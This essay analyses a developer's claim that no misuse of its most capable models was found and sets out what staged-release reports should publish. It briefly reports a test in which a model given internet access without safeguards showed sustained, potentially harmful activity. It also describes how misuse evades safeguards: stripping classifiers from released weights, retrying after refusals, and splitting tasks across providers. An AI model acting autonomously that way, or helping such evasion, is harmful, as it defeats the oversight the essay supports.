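Offering a model through a hosted service first lets the developer learn about some kinds of misuse while it can still stop them. This evidence only partly predicts what will happen if the developer publishes the weights, because users who run the model themselves can leave out the developer's classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. Finding little misuse on a hosted service with strong classifiers therefore reveals very little about what people will do without them. Before publishing the weights, the developer should have testers remove the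 safeguards and measure what the model can add to an attack, because it cannot reverse the decision, whatever it learns later.

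## Reading a claim that no misuse was found

Anthropic made a claim of this kind in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, Anthropic wrote, no case "involved the use of Claude Fable or Mythos-class models". The exception was a case of illicit distillation, Anthropic's term for when a company covertly trains a model on another model's answers, on a large scale and without permission. All the other cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

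### What the claim covers

The claim is about the cases in the report, which Anthropic described as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had identified and said were not typical. Anthropic could therefore have found routine misuse of Fable and left it out, and the claim would still be true. Serious misuse of its most capable public model would have been notable, so Anthropic is less likely to have left that out, but it had a commercial reason to prefer a report without such misuse.

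The chapter on hacking contains a broader statement, that "no malicious activity was found" on Fable or Mythos. This may mean that Anthropic found no hacking on these models at all, or only that it found none in the chapter's cases, since the first half of the sentence is about those cases.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeated the claim without explaining how Anthropic had chosen the cases. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) quoted the explanation but left out the claim. A WDBO story kept the important limit by referring to the cases Anthropic "included in its report".

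It is also unclear which model Anthropic would record in some cases. When Fable's safeguards detect a cybersecurity query, they pass it to a less capable model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. If a hacker chose Fable but a weaker model answered, Anthropic could count the case under either model.

The claim also covers only misuse by people. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a separate Anthropic document, mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and removed the normal safeguards. The institute reported sustained and potentially harmful activity by the model. Nobody was misusing it, so the incident doesn't contradict the claim, but someone who remembers only "no malicious activity" might think it does.

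### Which figures are missing

| What a reader needs | Published with the claim? |
|---|---|
| Accounts and account-days on Fable and Mythos | No |
| Detection sensitivity | No |
| Follow-up time | Not directly, but the release dates set a maximum |
| Who had access | In outline |
| How Anthropic looked for cases | For individual cases, but not for each model |

Who had access is the easiest detail to establish, since Fable 5 was open to the public and Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners. Follow-up was short. Fable's first users joined in June, at most 83 days before the end of August, and the model was suspended for 19 of those days.

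Anthropic found its cases in several ways. A research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company tipped it off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A classifier blocked a request about the chikungunya virus, which led investigators to the covert service for virologists. Internal investigations into weapons development uncovered the drone swarm and several similar projects. Anthropic didn't say how much of this effort went into Fable, so a reader can't tell whether investigators found no misuse after a thorough search or hardly looked.

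The case studies show that some misuse is hard to detect. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the work also had legitimate uses. In influence campaigns, Anthropic can no longer see an operation once it goes live and relies on outside research to learn what happened next.

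Monitoring of Fable may have been better than this. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers against distillation when it launched the model, and its 30-day retention rule gave investigators more to search. Both should raise detection sensitivity, but neither measures it.

### Would anyone expect a Fable case?

Before treating the absence of cases as good news, a reviewer should estimate how many cases to expect if people misused Fable as often as Anthropic's other models. Fable was available for about 65 of the 274 days from the start of December to the end of August. If it received 10% of all Claude use while it was available, and total use was steady throughout the period, it accounted for about 2.4% of use over the whole period.

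If Anthropic had picked 40 cases at random, the expected number involving Fable would be about one and the chance of none would be 38%, so a report without a Fable case would not be surprising. If Fable had instead received half of all use while it was available, the expected number would be 4.7 and the chance of none only 0.6%. A report without a Fable case would then be strong evidence that people misused Fable less often, or that Anthropic was worse at detecting its misuse.

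The figure of 40 is invented. Anthropic chose notable cases, which would probably favour Fable, but cases on a new model have had less time to surface. The calculation mainly shows how much a reader could learn from one unpublished number, Fable's share of use.

### How far the upper limit moves

A reviewer can also calculate the highest rate of misuse that is compatible with the claim. Leaving distillation aside, the count for Fable is zero. Anyone could sign up, so the selection factor is roughly 1. The calculation needs one new factor, *q*, the chance that Anthropic would include a detected case in its report:

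*p* ≈ 3/(*N* × *s* × *F* × *q*)

As before, *N* is the number of accounts, *s* the detection sensitivity and *F* the share of detectable cases that have surfaced. All the values below are assumptions.

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts that used Fable | 1 million | 100 million |
| Detection sensitivity | 6% | 70% |
| Share surfaced by the end of August | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of inclusion in the report | 10% | 100% |
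| Equivalent fully observed accounts | 600 | 35 million |
| Upper limit on the rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 12 million |
| Possible cases among these users | 5,000 | 9 |

The two limits differ by a factor of about 58,000. The number of accounts contributes a factor of 100 to that difference, so publishing it would narrow the range more than publishing any other single figure.

The last row does not depend on the number of accounts. If Anthropic would detect, count and publish only six of every 10,000 cases, then 5,000 cases could produce none in the report, whether Fable had one million users or 100 million. To judge how much misuse has already happened, a reader therefore mainly needs to know how well Anthropic detects it. To predict how much misuse another ten million users would commit, the reader also needs the number of accounts.

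The evidence is weaker still for Mythos. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing. Even if all of them had used a Mythos model from the start and Anthropic would have published every case it detected, the optimistic values for *s* and *F* put the upper limit at about 4% of such organisations. The pessimistic values set no limit. Neither result applies to the public, because Anthropic had vetted the partners.

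### Why there might be no cases

Several explanations fit the claim, and they have different consequences for the next release.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The safeguards worked | Known attackers made serious attempts on Fable, failed and left, and testers' planted attacks also failed |
| Attackers used other models | The same groups stayed active elsewhere, and Fable's logs show that few of them tried it |
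| Anthropic missed the cases | Outside investigators trace an attack to a Fable account that Anthropic had not flagged |
| The cases had not yet surfaced | Later reports describe operations that began on Fable before September |
| Anthropic left the cases out or recorded them under another model | A full list of detected cases includes misuse that began with a request to Fable |

The best evidence for the safeguards is the distillation exception, which appears to be the case of Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could see Zhipu try, fail and leave. But this was one lab collecting training data, and a criminal who needs a single working exploit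 might persist longer.

The bird-flu researcher's case provides similar evidence. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Both belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that they provided mostly clerical help, much less than a more capable model would have.

In both cases, the safeguards worked by sending people to other models, so the first two explanations can be true together. A reviewer still needs to know how many people made a serious attempt with Fable first, because one case of misuse is possible whether the safeguards are excellent or useless. Suppose 1,000 attackers want help with hacking. There would be one case if all of them tried Fable and the safeguards stopped 999. There would also be one case if only one attacker tried Fable and the safeguards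 failed.

As developers retire weaker models and cut the price of stronger ones, people who had no reason to try Fable may start using it. If the misuse count was low because they were absent, it will then rise, even if Fable hasn't changed.

The criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to a pre-release Claude model, but none worked. This is evidence that access controls kept out one determined group, and that not every attacker is content with older models.

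### Did attackers go elsewhere?

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using tools that let AI agents carry out an attack. The tools' makers had designed them for testing defences, but attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC named six such tools and considered Artex the most prominent.

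The agency added that none of the weaknesses being attacked were new. Attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs, none of which requires the most capable model available. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that the safeguards on the older models attackers use "are easy to overcome". If a model refuses, attackers start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

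Some attackers also used other companies' products. Fortune (2026) reports that the security firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking criminals had used Cursor, SpaceX's coding assistant, to break into seven companies during the year.

This evidence makes displacement plausible, but it doesn't show that displacement explains Anthropic's claim. The NCSC's increase began in September, after the period Anthropic's report covers. Neither article gives the share of attacks that involved each model. The evidence about resellers is also ambiguous, because they may sell access to Claude.

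Even the attackers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found a reseller that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also found that the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users. An investigator who finds that an attacker paid for Kimi therefore cannot be certain that Kimi wrote the malware, although this isn't a problem when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

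Several developers would need to compare their records of the same attackers to test properly for displacement. If a group's accounts at one company became inactive in the same week its activity began at another, displacement would be the likely explanation. Anthropic already shares findings about individual operations with other labs, so comparing records would extend an existing practice.

### When "not yet observed" goes out of date

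The NCSC's announcement also shows how quickly a claim of absence can become outdated. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

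The statements do not strictly conflict, since the first two concerned attacks in general. But if the rise began in early September, it took almost 12 weeks to become public, about as long as from Fable's launch to the end of August. If misuse of Fable took as long to recognise, it would be missing from Anthropic's report.

Late cases may also take months to reach the public. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next came ten months later, in September 2026. A reviewer should check each later threat report and system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for operations that began during the original period, and revise the count if there are any. Anthropic's November pause over the quality of its classifiers is a reason not to assume that similar safeguards would protect the next model, though it does not show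 that the classifiers had failed on Fable.

### How other developers report an absence

OpenAI's reports make a different kind of claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI concluded that the overall effort was large and sustained.

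A refusal is better evidence about safeguards than an absence of cases, because it shows that somebody tried to misuse the model. But one refusal doesn't give a failure rate, and the person can turn to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, and the 2025 report of the same name had already noted that this was becoming more common. One Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. If each developer sees only one harmless-looking step, each could truthfully report finding no misuse.

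OpenAI also discloses some operations individually. In August 2026 it announced that it had banned a group of Russian users who were promoting a think tank, as Fortune reports. Individual announcements get information out sooner than an occasional collection of cases, but a month without one is not a finding that no misuse occurred.

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team wrote that hackers were using Gemini to become more productive but were not yet developing novel capabilities. This claim is more about the severity of misuse than its frequency, and it applies only to the models of the time. By 2026, a group in China was using Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

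Readers therefore cannot use these statements to rank the companies by safety. Anthropic reported which models appeared in its selected cases, OpenAI reported what its model refused, and Google reported what attackers failed to achieve. To compare the companies, a reader would need each one to define a case the same way, report how much its models were used, and estimate the share of misuse it detects.

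### What a staged-release report should publish

Some of these details could help attackers. If a developer publishes how often its monitoring misses each kind of misuse, attackers will choose the kind it misses most. The developer can instead publish an overall range and give the breakdown to an outside auditor. Most of the other details would be of little use to attackers.

| What to publish | Reason |
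|---|---|
| The case definition and the date it was fixed | Readers can check that the developer did not narrow it after seeing the results |
| The model versions and safeguards each group received, with dates of changes | Results from one product may not apply to another |
| How the developer counts requests that a fallback model answers | Misuse aimed at a new model could otherwise appear under an old one |
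| Accounts, account-days, and the people or organisations behind them | Without them, nobody can calculate a rate |
| Who could join, how the developer vetted them, and any known intruders | Readers need this to judge how far the results apply to the public |
| How staff looked for cases, and the hours they spent on each model | Finding nothing means little if nobody looked |
| The share of planted cases found, and how testers designed them | This is the most direct estimate of detection sensitivity |
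| The share of use for which the developer keeps no conversations | Reviewers cannot re-examine misuse there |
| The cut-off date, the length of follow-up and the assumed delays | Slow harms may not have surfaced |
| Serious attempts, harmful outputs and completed harms, counted separately | These separate strong safeguards from a lack of interest |
| Unclear cases | Leaving them out can turn several possible cases into zero |
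| The total number of detected cases, and how the developer chose the ones it describes | A selection of notable cases cannot show how common misuse is |
| Upper limits under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions | Readers can see whether the decision depends on a guess |
| Red-team results, including the time testers spent and the bypasses they found | These cover attackers whom the stage excluded |
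| The rule for widening access, written beforehand, and whether the release met it | Readers can tell whether the evidence determined the decision |
| The date of the next update, and corrections for late cases | A count of zero may change after publication |
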